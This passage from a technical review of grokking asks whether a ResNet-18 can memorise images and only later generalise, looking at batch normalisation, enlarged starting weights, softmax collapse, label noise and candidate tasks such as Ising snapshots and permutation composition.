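| 0.15 | Fell clearly later than training loss | Small delay |
| 0.3 | The network never generalised perfectly | No significant delay |

The experiment is tiny, its code has a known bug, and an AI agent wrote most of the post. The noise-free run also may not test generalisation. According to the post, the noise level controls both the noise in each pixel and the random variation in the blobs. At zero, every image of a class should be identical, so the test images would be copies of the training images. High test loss before a late fall could not then be a failure to generalise.

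Batch normalisation is one possible cause, if the network used it. During testing, it normally uses running averages instead of the current batch's mean and standard deviation. With a common setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average, so about 12% of the arbitrary starting value remains after 20 steps, a fifth of a 100-step run. The bug is another possible cause. At a noise level of 0.15, test loss dipped below training loss, which Liu did not expect. The post is a useful warning about loss curves but poor evidence about how ResNets generalise.

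On real photographs, Das and colleagues found that loss and accuracy disagreed in the other direction. They trained the nine-layer ResNet with Adam, batches of 16 and small starting weights. Its loss on the validation images, which were held out from training, was lowest at about epoch 6, when its accuracy on them was 83.1%. By epoch 300 the loss had risen, but accuracy was 87.9%.

Loss can rise while accuracy improves because the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Suppose it classifies 83 of 100 images correctly with 90% confidence and gives the correct class a probability of 10% on the rest. The average loss is 0.48. Later, it classifies 88 correctly with 99.9% confidence but gives the correct class a probability of only 0.01% on the other 12. The average loss is now 1.11, although accuracy has risen by five points. A late gain in accuracy can therefore be missed in a loss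 curve, and the curve can also suggest a gain that never happened.

### Why batch normalisation blunts large starting weights

In a plain 18-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation, multiplying the starting weights by eight multiplies the output by 8¹⁸, or about 10¹⁶, which strongly favours lazy training. Batch normalisation removes most of this effect.

Let w be the weights of one filter and z = w · x its output before normalisation. Batch normalisation computes

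BN(z) = g(z − m)/s + b,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of z over the batch, and g and b are a learned gain and shift. If we multiply w by a positive number c, then z, m and s all become c times as large, and the result stays the same. The loss L therefore doesn't change either:

L(cw) = L(w).

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

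The gradient is c times smaller. Gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, and the weights themselves are c times larger, so the size of the step relative to the weights is

η‖∇L(cw)‖ / ‖cw‖ = (1/c²) × η‖∇L(w)‖ / ‖w‖.

Multiplying these starting weights by c = 8 makes the gradient an eighth as large, so each step is 64 times smaller relative to the weights. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) contains the rule for the gradient. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018) concluded in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* that multiplying these weights by c is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by c². For c = 8, a learning rate of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.0016.

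The slowdown is smaller for Adam. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* explains that Adam-type optimisers roughly cancel the size of the gradient, so only the increase in weight size reduces the relative step, which falls by a factor of c instead of c². With c = 8, Adam slows down eightfold.

Without weight decay, the slowdown can last a long time. Arora and colleagues show that the gradient is always at right angles to weights of this kind, so each step of gradient descent can only lengthen them, adding η²‖∇L‖² to their squared norm. With weights eight times as large, the amount added is 64 times smaller and the squared norm is 64 times larger, so the norm barely changes. Weight decay shrinks these weights, which doesn't directly affect the network's output but makes later steps larger relative to the weights.

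The derivation covers all the convolutions in a standard ResNet-18, because batch normalisation follows each of them. It is exact except for a tiny constant that most software adds to prevent division by zero. It does not cover:

- the final layer, whose output goes straight to the loss. Eightfold weights there still make the class scores eight times as large, apart from any bias.
- the learned gains and shifts of the normalisation layers, whose size generally does matter.
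- versions of ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, including those in which Humayun and colleagues studied delayed robustness.

Large starting weights can therefore still push a normalised ResNet towards lazy training, mainly by reducing how quickly its filters change. The final layer can then fit the training images using features that have hardly changed from their random start. Such features can leave test accuracy near chance in modular addition, but in a convolutional network trained on photographs they already carry useful information.

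Truong and colleagues concluded that the weight norm matters more than the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate adjusted for the size of the weights, because changing the learning rate altered the grokking delay only about twofold. But the two are not separate causes in the convolutional layers of a normalised ResNet, where the norm affects learning only through the size of each update relative to the weights.

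### The 2026 sweep of starting weights

Das and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights directly. They drew each layer's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit, and varied σ from 0.1 to 2.5. Their main experiment trained 6,250 copies of a nine-layer ResNet with batch normalisation, using five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. Each copy trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs without augmentation. SGD and Adam used no weight decay, and two of the other optimisers used a very small amount.

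A common choice for ReLU networks is σ = √2 (about 1.4), so even the largest σ used made the starting weights less than twice their usual size. But the learning rate started at 0.001, a hundredth of the standard 0.1. By the c² rule, the lower learning rate and larger weights together made the filters' relative steps about 300 times smaller than usual at the start of the SGD runs with σ = 2.5, a bigger slowdown than the factor of 64 from eightfold weights.

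The table shows validation accuracy when the network first fitted its training set and at the end of the run.

| σ | Optimiser | Batch size | Epoch of fitting | Accuracy at fitting | Accuracy at epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SGD | 128 | 11 | 81.7% | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | SGD | 256 | 14 | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | Adam | 128 | 17 | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| 2.5 | SGD | 128 | 79 | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| 2.5 | SGD | 256 | 153 | 58.2% | 58.7% |
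| 2.5 | Adam | 256 | 8 | 78.7% | 86.1% |

Large starting weights made SGD slower to fit the data and much worse on new images. They had less effect on Adam, as the derivation would suggest. With batches of 128, test accuracy varied across values of σ by 26.5 points for SGD and 4.3 points for Adam. The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of scaling the normalised layers, because Das and colleagues also scaled the final layer's weights.

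The fitting times are less reliable than the accuracies. For SGD with σ = 2.5 and batches of 128, one of the paper's tables gives 79 epochs and another gives 222, although both use the same 99.5% threshold. The discrepancy matters little for the search for grokking, because accuracy in that setting was about 60% at both the earlier fitting time and the end.

The largest rise after fitting was about ten points, for SGD with σ = 0.1 and batches of 256. The network fitted the data at epoch 14 and had made nearly all of this gain by about epoch 21. Adam's seven-point gain in the last row is a better example of late improvement, because the network fitted its training set after eight epochs but reached its lowest validation loss around epoch 80. This would count as a long delay with a test threshold of 85%, but the network was already classifying nearly four in five new images correctly when the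 delay began.

Training for longer made no visible difference. Das and colleagues trained the network with SGD for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, or 12.5 million steps with batches of 16. For σ = 2.5, test accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 65.4% in the 300-epoch runs. These figures come from the point of lowest validation loss, so they would not include a late gain in accuracy that came with a rising loss. They would normally include a jump to near-perfect accuracy, because that would usually lower the loss. The long experiment used only one random seed and no weight decay, so it provides little evidence about delays caused by weight decay.

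Deeper networks failed in a different way, by not fitting the training data at high σ when trained with SGD. With batches of 128, a 56-layer ResNet took about 52 epochs to fit the data at σ = 0.1 and 115 at σ = 0.5, and it never fitted the data at σ = 1 or above. A 110-layer ResNet fitted the data at σ = 1 after about 237 epochs but not at 1.8 or 2.5. At σ = 2.5, the 56-layer network reached 61% training accuracy and 47% test accuracy, so it had neither memorised the photographs nor stayed at chance on new ones. With Adam, both networks fitted the data within about 66 to 94 epochs at every value of σ tested. Early stopping ended each run after 30 epochs without improvement, so these experiments were poorly suited to finding a late rise in test accuracy.

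Adding weight decay to the nine-layer network had a much larger effect than training longer. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 128 and σ = 2.5, test accuracy was 64.3% without weight decay and 88.4% with a weight decay of 0.01. With weight decay, the starting weights hardly mattered, since accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across the values of σ. Das and colleagues did not report when this improvement occurred. If most of it came after the network had fitted its training set, weaker weight decay might postpone it further and produce a visible delay on photographs. The delayed rise would start from about 60% accuracy rather than from chance.

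## Can the training recipe force a delay on image data?

The training recipe can force a delay, at least for small fully connected networks and simple images. When such a network trains on only 1,000 handwritten digits and starts with weights several times larger than usual, its test accuracy stays low long after it has fitted the training set, and then rises. The experiments that established this recipe did not use ResNets and needed unusual settings. In 2026, one group argued that the delay is an artefact of those settings.

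### The MNIST recipe

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, developed the recipe from an idea about weight norms. Earlier researchers had found that networks generalise best when the norm lies in a certain range. To see how the norm affects the loss, Liu and colleagues fixed it at a value r and looked for the weights of that size with the lowest training loss:

w*(r) = argmin L_train(w), over all w with ‖w‖ = r.

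They did this by rescaling the weights to norm r after every step. Then they plotted the training and test loss of w*(r) for many values of r.

The training loss curve is L-shaped. The loss starts high because very small weights cannot fit the data, but beyond a certain norm it is flat and close to zero. The test loss curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm r_c. A network with a norm above r_c can therefore fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new examples. If training starts there, the network soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and its gradient almost vanishes. After that, only weight decay or some weaker influence moves it towards r_c. Liu and colleagues call this the LU mechanism. If weight decay alone reduces the norm, the delay is the time it takes to shrink the norm from its starting value to r_c.

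They first tested this on a small regression task, in which one network learned to copy another from 100 examples, and counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. With starting weights twice the standard size, the network never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner with a weight decay of 1. With starting weights half the standard size, it generalised quickly with all three weight decay settings. For the larger starting weights, memorisation time did not depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it.

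On this account, grokking is rare in ordinary training because standard starting weights are usually no larger than r_c. To produce it on MNIST, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied all the starting weights by a constant α greater than 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units using AdamW and squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine.

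This network has three layers of weights, so without biases, α = 6 multiplies its output by 6³ = 216, which strongly favours lazy training. In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalisation would cancel most of this increase.

The small training set matters because more data widens the range of weight norms at which the network generalises. With enough images, the delay shrinks or disappears even if the starting weights are large. As in modular arithmetic, the time to generalise rises steeply as the training set shrinks towards a critical size.

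The delay also appears only at some training settings. In an appendix to *Towards Understanding Grokking*, which uses the same recipe, Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay and the learning rate of the last layer. When both were high, the network could not fit the training set. As they were lowered, the network first generalised promptly, then grokked, and finally memorised the training set without generalising.

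### How long the delay lasts

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) gives a timeline for a close copy of the recipe, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Training accuracy jumped at about step 100 and levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy stayed low until about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000. One pass through the 1,000 images takes five steps, so the peak came after about 200,000 epochs.

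The size of the delay depends heavily on the thresholds for memorisation and generalisation. If we date memorisation to step 10,000, test accuracy began to rise about ten times later, but if we date it to step 100,000, the rise began almost immediately. In another copy of the recipe, from *Two Speeds of Learning*, final test accuracy was only about 80%, which is below every test threshold that researchers commonly use for modular arithmetic. By those standards the network never generalised, although its test accuracy did rise a long way from a low plateau, which no ordinary ResNet run on photographs has done.

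Weight decay explains some of these delays. With α = 9, Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise on MNIST was inversely proportional to weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. At their learning rate of 0.001, shrinking the weight norm from nine times its standard value to the standard value would take about 2,200 steps at a weight decay of 1 and 22,000 at 0.1. With weaker weight decay, the network generalised sooner than this relationship predicts, and they suggested that implicit regularisation was responsible.

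That other influence must be substantial. The run in *Two Speeds of Learning* used α = 6, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0002. With these settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only 18% over the run's million steps, and would need about nine million steps to undo the enlargement. Yet test accuracy rose within the run. In Prakash and Martin's main experiment, test accuracy also rose without any weight decay, while the weight norm grew. The LU mechanism therefore fits the runs with strong weight decay much better than those with little or none.

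### Why the delay is weaker than in arithmetic

Liu and colleagues also looked for delays in text and chemistry. They trained a recurrent network on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size and a weight decay of 1. It fitted the reviews within about 100 steps and generalised gradually from around step 1,000. A network that predicts a property of molecules had a late drop in test loss, at about step 10,000, when its starting weights were three times the usual size. With standard starting weights, neither network had a long delay.

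They attribute the difference from arithmetic to how much each task depends on learning good features. They estimate that feature quality determines whether test accuracy is 95% or 100% on MNIST, and whether it is near chance or perfect on modular addition.

To test this on MNIST, they replaced the images with a blend of two versions:

R = m R_raw + (1 − m) R_ideal.

R_raw is the original image. R_ideal is an image whose pixels all equal the digit's label, so every picture of a 2 becomes a uniform grid of 2s. Lowering m from 1 to 0 therefore makes the input progressively easier. With all 60,000 images, lowering m barely changed the training or test loss, which suggests that the raw pixels are already a good starting point. In a similar experiment with addition, better inputs greatly reduced the test loss but had little effect on the training loss. A network learning addition can thus fit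 its training examples without much pressure to improve its features, even though it needs better ones for new examples.

Two other groups studied what changes inside a network before its test accuracy rises. As *Two Speeds of Learning* recounts, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the network's kernel, its measure of similarity between inputs, at different times in training. For two kernels K₁ and K₂, their distance was

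1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance is zero if the kernels have the same pattern, even if one is larger. In purely lazy training it would stay close to zero. Zheng and colleagues found that it changed noticeably before test accuracy began to rise, so the features were already changing during the plateau.

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, observed grokking on MNIST with a modified loss and no weight decay. The weight norm rose, which is further evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. Golechha also proposed measures of progress during the plateau, including the share of nearly inactive units and how much the network's predictions change when a tenth of its weights are set to zero. Prakash and Martin tried these measures on their own MNIST network. The measures changed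 before and during the rise in test accuracy, but gave no clear warning of what happened next.

### A collapse after the late rise

Prakash and Martin continued training for ten million steps, or two million epochs. Without weight decay, test accuracy fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call "anti-grokking". Chance is 10% for ten digits, so this was not the return to chance that their abstract describes. Average test accuracy also fell, from 97% to 68%, in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

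This differs from the "ungrokking" that Varma and colleagues produced by moving a trained network to a smaller training set. Here the training set stayed the same, and the MNIST network had no weight decay to favour one solution over another.

Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few extreme weights. To detect these weights, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix W, which destroys any pattern but keeps the values, and computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW. For a matrix of ordinary random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a known range. They call an eigenvalue far above that range a "correlation trap". The first layer had no traps when test accuracy peaked and an average of 7.5 after the collapse. One of its weights had reached about −14.8, although most were near zero. The layer's strongest input pattern had also come to look like a digit, so they concluded that the network had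 memorised particular training images.

Traps alone don't explain the size of the collapse. With a weight decay of 0.01, the first layer still developed two traps and the second layer one, but test accuracy fell only slightly. The optimiser is another possible cause. Prakash and Martin used AdamW, which is susceptible to the instability that van den Beemt and colleagues found with Adam in similar MNIST networks. Repeating the run with AMSGrad would help test this. Testing this network only at the end of training would have missed most of its late improvement.

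### Why cross-entropy weakens the recipe

These MNIST experiments used squared error, whereas ResNet-18 and most other image classifiers use cross-entropy. Enlarged starting weights are less effective with cross-entropy, and Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, suggest that rounding errors are the reason. The errors arise in the softmax, which turns the class scores z into probabilities:

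p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

If y is the correct class and p_y is the probability the network gives it, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is p_y − 1. Suppose there are two classes and the correct score is 17 higher than the other. In the softmax denominator, the other class's term is then e^−17, or about 0.00000004, times the correct class's term. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1.00000004 to 1, so p_y comes out as exactly 1 and the gradient for the correct score is zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In 64-bit arithmetic, it takes a gap of about 37.

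The wrong class's score still receives a small gradient at this point, but that isn't enough to keep the network learning. When Prieto and colleagues removed the correct-class gradients from a network that was generalising on modular addition, its progress stopped.

Scores grow this large because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its scores by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. With two classes, raising the gap between the scores from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from about 0.0067 to 0.000045. Training can do this by enlarging the weights, which Prieto and colleagues call "naïve loss minimisation". In their networks' output layers, the cosine similarity between the training updates and the direction that enlarges the weights reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the updates only enlarged the scores.

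They tested the explanation with two changes to training. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − z) if z < 0.

With 40% of the table for addition modulo 113 and no weight decay, a network with the ordinary softmax stayed at chance on the test set, while one with StableMax grokked. The second change removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights θ:

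∇_⊥L = ∇L − [(θ · ∇L)/(θ · θ)] θ.

Networks trained this way generalised with almost no delay. On this view, weight decay helps by repeatedly shrinking the weights as they grow, which keeps the scores small enough for learning to continue.

Prieto and colleagues repeated an earlier MNIST experiment with cross-entropy loss, 200 training images and starting weights 100 times the usual size. Early in training, nearly all the examples were in softmax collapse. The network stopped improving without weight decay. When weight decay was added, the weight norm fell, the collapse eased and test accuracy jumped. The jump started from above chance, whereas with squared error it can start from chance.

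Squared error avoids the problem because it penalizes scores that are too large. If the target is 1, a score of 10 has a squared error of 81, so training has to reduce it. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize a large score for the correct class. After the weights are enlarged, a network trained with squared error therefore has large errors to correct, while one trained with cross-entropy can have no usable gradient on the examples it already gets right.

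Squared error alone isn't always enough to make a network generalise. In Prieto and colleagues' tests without regularisation, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise at any output scale. That result does not hold for every task, since Prakash and Martin's MNIST network had two hidden layers and generalised without weight decay. But it is still a reason to include weight decay in any attempt with a much deeper network.

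Prieto and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on photographs to see whether their methods helped in ordinary training. These runs lasted 100 epochs, with data augmentation and a weight decay of 0.0001. The table gives test accuracy, except for ImageNet, where it gives validation accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
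| Gradient along the weights removed | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% |

StableMax made little difference on CIFAR and lowered accuracy on ImageNet. If softmax collapse had been preventing a large improvement in these networks, StableMax should have raised accuracy substantially. The runs were too short to rule out a much later effect, but nothing in them suggests that ordinary ResNet-18 training hides the kind of delay found in modular addition.

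The MNIST recipes differ in several ways at once:

| Source | Training images | Starting weights | Loss | Weight decay | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (sweep) | 1,000 | 9 times standard | Squared error | Varied | Rises late; sooner with more weight decay, up to a point |
| *Two Speeds of Learning* | 1,000 | 6 times | Squared error | 0.0002 | Rises late to about 80% |
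| Prakash and Martin | 1,000 | 8 times | Squared error | None | Rises late, then falls to about 50% |
| Prakash and Martin | 1,000 | 8 times | Squared error | 0.01 | Rises late, then falls slightly |
| Prieto and colleagues | 200 | 100 times | Cross-entropy | None | Stops improving |
| Prieto and colleagues | 200 | 100 times | Cross-entropy | Used | Jumps late, but not from chance |

### Is the MNIST delay an artefact?

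In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues argue that the MNIST delay has a different cause from grokking on arithmetic. They divide a network into two parts:

f(x) = W φ(x).

The encoder φ is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input into a list of features, called the input's representation. The readout W is the last layer, which turns those features into class scores. A network can do badly on new examples because its features are poor or because its readout uses good features badly, and test accuracy alone does not show which is the cause.

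To separate them, the researchers freeze the encoder at many points in training and fit a new last layer, called a linear probe, with strong weight decay. The probe's test accuracy indicates how useful the features are. They also estimate the critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the features has at least an even chance of letting a linear boundary separate the classes. A lower number means the classes are easier to tell apart. A third measure, kernel-label alignment, is high when examples with the same label have similar features.

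Chou and colleagues applied these measures to modular addition, composing permutations, and a parity task in which the label depends on three hidden bits. In each case the critical dimension fell gradually. Roughly 20–80% of the fall on training examples, and 5–50% on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise, so the features were improving during the plateau. Alignment was higher on the training examples than on the test examples, so updates to the readout favoured the training set. This gap closed as the network generalised. They conclude that grokking happens when the readout learns faster than the encoder, and that a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed until test accuracy jumps, is wrong.

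They propose four warning signs that a delay has some other cause:

1. The network's gap between training and test accuracy is much larger than the probe's, so the readout is overfitting.
2. The probe's accuracy falls and the critical dimension rises, so the features are getting worse.
3. The probe is much more accurate than the network, so the readout is making poor use of the features.
4. The features align better with a misleading signal, such as incorrect labels, than with the true one.

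The MNIST network showed the first two signs before its test accuracy rose. Its features deteriorated during the plateau, whereas features in the arithmetic tasks improved. Chou and colleagues therefore consider the MNIST case spurious. The network does classify more new digits correctly late in training, but they attribute this to recovery from a harmful starting point instead of the slow discovery of better features.

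The difference in the measurements is good evidence that similar accuracy curves can have different causes. The comparison with standard training is weaker because Chou and colleagues made two changes when they removed the delay. They reduced the starting weights from six times the standard size to the standard size, and they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. We can't tell which change removed the warning signs. Training on 1,000 images with standard starting weights, and on 10,000 with enlarged ones, would separate their effects.

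Their other argument is that the network finished at around 80% accuracy, while a support vector machine (SVM) can easily reach nearly 98% "on the same task". They don't cite a source for the 98% figure or say how many images the SVM was trained on. That accuracy is typical of a good SVM trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, and an SVM trained on only 1,000, as the network was, would do worse. The recipe may well harm learning, but the 18-point difference probably also reflects having 60 times less data. A fair comparison would train both classifiers on the same 1,000 images.

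Delays that researchers have to force can also be worth studying, as Chou and colleagues accept. In *Omnigrok*, the forced delay on MNIST images helped to identify a factor that matters for transformers on modular addition, which grok with standard starting weights. If too large a weight norm causes the delay, keeping the norm small should remove it. Liu and colleagues held the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value, and training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

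Grokking on arithmetic also depends on the experimenter's choices. Modular addition experiments usually give each number its own input, so a pair of numbers modulo 113 becomes a list of 226 values. Prieto and colleagues instead used a random string of 14 bits for each number, which made the pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay. A result therefore can't be dismissed just because its setting is unusual. The stronger objection to the MNIST recipe is that its effect seems to disappear when image classifiers are trained in the normal way.

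### Late improvement with wrong labels

ResNet-18 can show a large late improvement on photographs if some of the training labels are wrong. In this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again during one run. Nakkiran and colleagues (2021) studied it by adding label noise, and Chou and colleagues reproduced it in a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10's small images. They gave 10% or 20% of the training images a fixed, random incorrect label, then trained for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps, with Adam, data augmentation and no weight decay.

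Test accuracy rose, fell, and later partly or fully recovered. The dip was deeper with 20% label noise than with 10%. This differs from grokking, where test accuracy stays near chance for a long time before it rises. Here the network had already learned to classify new photographs before the dip, and the late rise recovered lost accuracy. The training labels in standard grokking tasks are also all correct, so a network can fit them all by learning the true rule, while a ResNet-18 trained on noisy labels has to memorise the incorrect labels to fit them.

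The last three warning signs appeared in these runs. The probe was more accurate than the network on correctly labelled images, so the features contained information that the readout was not using. While test accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose and alignment with the true labels declined. During the recovery, the features of the training images aligned better with the noisy labels than with the true ones. Chou and colleagues take this to mean that the wrong labels had come to dominate the readout's updates, but this does not explain why test accuracy improved.

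With no label noise, the double descent disappeared, and the ResNet-18's test accuracy kept rising after the network had fitted its training set. The run was longer than the million steps that Power and colleagues used to show grokking on modular division, yet test accuracy never plateaued near chance. The run had no weight decay, so it cannot rule out a delay that weight decay would eventually end, but such a delay would require the network to memorise the training photographs before it learned to recognise new ones.

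## What task would make a ResNet-18 memorise first and generalise later?

The most promising candidate is modular addition with the numbers drawn as pictures. Arithmetic tables produce long delays between memorising and generalising without enlarged starting weights, and drawing the numbers lets an image classifier process them. The closest test so far is in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), where a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, grokked modular addition from pictures of letters that stood for numbers. There seems to be no published run of a ResNet-18 on such a task. Other researchers have found delays with images that follow a physical rule, with simple local rules and with datasets that have rare subclasses, but these suit ResNet-18 less well than arithmetic does.

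### Snapshots of a magnet

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet. Each point on a grid holds a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy of the grid is

E = −Σ σᵢσⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs of spins. The energy is low when most neighbours agree. A snapshot of the grid is a black-and-white image whose label follows from a rule, so the task lies somewhere between photographs and arithmetic.

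Two groups reported grokking on Ising snapshots in 2025, but only one used a convolutional network. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer to tell ordered snapshots from disordered ones, using 300 training snapshots of 16 × 16 spins. They counted a run as grokking if, after fitting the training set, the network took longer to generalise than it had taken to fit. They marked each point as the time when the relevant accuracy came within 5% of the run's best. By this definition, grokking began when they multiplied the starting weights by about 3.

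Manning-Coe and colleagues used the same method on addition modulo 113, with a fully connected network and 70% of the table for training. Grokking began at a multiplier of only 0.4, which makes the starting weights well below the standard size, whereas the Ising task needed weights well above it. The two networks had different architectures, so the task may not account for the whole difference. During the plateau before test accuracy rose, they could measure progress inside the addition network but found none inside the Ising network.

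In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers on 4,000 examples to sort 8 × 8 snapshots into four energy ranges. With starting weights seven times the usual size and a little weight decay, test accuracy eventually rose to about 83%. Without weight decay it stayed at about 55%, and with standard starting weights the delay before generalisation disappeared. Chance is 25% with four classes, so the network had learned something useful before the late rise.

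One of their tests shows how poorly the network generalised during the plateau. They made test images by flipping two spins in each training snapshot, which left about 80% of the labels unchanged, so a classifier that gave each altered snapshot its original label would have been about 80% accurate. The network's accuracy was only 55% during the plateau and later rose to about 85%.

Hutchison and Yevick chose a fully connected network because, in their words, grokking is "largely suppressed" in convolutional ones. A short calculation suggests why this would be true of the Ising task. For two neighbouring spins,

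σᵢσⱼ = |σᵢ + σⱼ| − 1 = ReLU(σᵢ + σⱼ) + ReLU(−σᵢ − σⱼ) − 1.

Two filters can therefore compute this product for every horizontal pair in the image, and two more can do it for every vertical pair. Average pooling then gives the energy, apart from small errors at the edges. ResNet-18 already contains these operations, so it starts close to the rule it has to learn.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) provides similar evidence from MNIST handwritten digits, comparing how tightly fully connected and convolutional networks group images of the same digit. It reports that the convolutional network's groups were already tight when it first fitted the training set, while the fully connected network's groups tightened later. A task that brings out a long delay in ResNet-18 should therefore be one where convolution and pooling give little help.

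### Local rules and rare subclasses

A local rule is even easier for a convolutional network. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) studied rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are only eight cases to learn. They argued that this locality causes grokking and that grokking should appear for any local rule.

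The researchers tested this on tensor networks, which are models that multiply together many small arrays of numbers, not on convolutional networks. In one set of runs, they trained only the final linear classifier. In one of these runs, test error levelled off after training error had reached zero and then fell to zero, but two runs with different starting weights had no such plateau. The plateau was much smaller than in standard grokking, which the researchers attributed to the simplicity of the problem. In their solvable models, the delay was longer when the two classes lay closer together.

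ResNet-18's 3 × 3 filters cover a cell and both its neighbours, and two random rows of 32 cells will usually contain all eight cases of the rule, so the network would have almost nothing to memorise except the rule itself. Applying rule 30 several times before asking for the answer would make the task harder. After five applications, each cell depends on 11 starting cells, which can form 2,048 patterns. This might produce a longer delay, but the answer would still depend on nearby cells, which favours convolution.

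Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Grokking Explained* that grokking has a different cause, a mismatch between the training and test data. They built artificial datasets with four classes, each divided into subclasses, and made some subclasses rare in the training set. In one example with 2,000 training points, each common subclass had 416 points and each rare one had 84. Test accuracy plateaued when they left the rare subclasses out entirely, but rose late in training when they included even a few examples.

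In a second dataset, subclasses of the same class were more similar to each other than to subclasses of other classes. Test accuracy then rose late even when some subclasses were missing from the training data, presumably because the network could learn about them from similar subclasses.

These experiments do not show that the mismatch alone causes grokking. Carvalho and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by eight in every experiment, which can delay generalisation by itself, and they also saw delays when all subclasses were equally common. They tested fully connected networks and transformers on this artificial data. They also mention an MNIST experiment that uses a ResNet to divide the digits into subclasses, but the results section covers only the artificial datasets.

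The design also makes a plateau near chance unlikely. Suppose half the test images come from common subclasses and half from rare ones. A network that has learned only the common ones gets at least half the test images right, and with four classes, random guesses on the rest would raise its accuracy to about 62%. Skewed sampling could still explain some late gains on photographs, such as when a network learns to recognise an unusual breed of dog long after the common ones, but these gains would not be grokking in the strict sense.

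### Supplying or withholding the structure of a task

Three experiments from 2026 are more useful for choosing a task because they kept the rule fixed and varied the information the network had about it.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, mainly studied the composition of permutations of five objects. Each of the 120 permutations enters the network as a separate input, so the network starts with no information about how they are related. The symmetries of the task single out a 16-dimensional part of this 120-dimensional input space, which they can calculate before training. This part has the same role as the angles that networks use for modular addition.

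A normal network memorised its training set within 400 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise. When confined to the 16 useful dimensions, the network generalised after 150 steps, before it had fitted the training set. Confining it to 16 random dimensions instead limited training accuracy to 14%.

They also withheld structure. In one version, the network could distinguish only even permutations from odd ones, meaning those that take an even or odd number of swaps to produce. This determines whether the answer is even or odd but leaves 60 possible permutations, so no network can be right more than about once in 60 times, however long it trains. The trained networks levelled off at about this limit.

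Jeong and colleagues also rotated the network's representations of the inputs towards the useful dimensions at step 5,000, during the plateau, and then continued training. The network generalised 2.4 times faster, compared with only 1.1 times faster after an equally large rotation towards random dimensions. On these tasks, much of the delay is therefore the time the network takes to find the right representation.

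In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) supplied structure less directly. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, with a second training objective that rewarded similar representations for examples in the same group, and varied how the groups were chosen.

| How the examples were grouped | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
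|---|---|
| No second objective | 10 of 10 |
| By a + b, the correct answer | 22 of 30 |
| By a − b | 14 of 15 |
| At random | 0 of 20 |

Random groups prevented generalisation, probably because the network could satisfy the second objective only by memorising them. Grouping by a − b did much less harm. Although a − b is the wrong answer to the addition problem, a network can compute it from the same angles.

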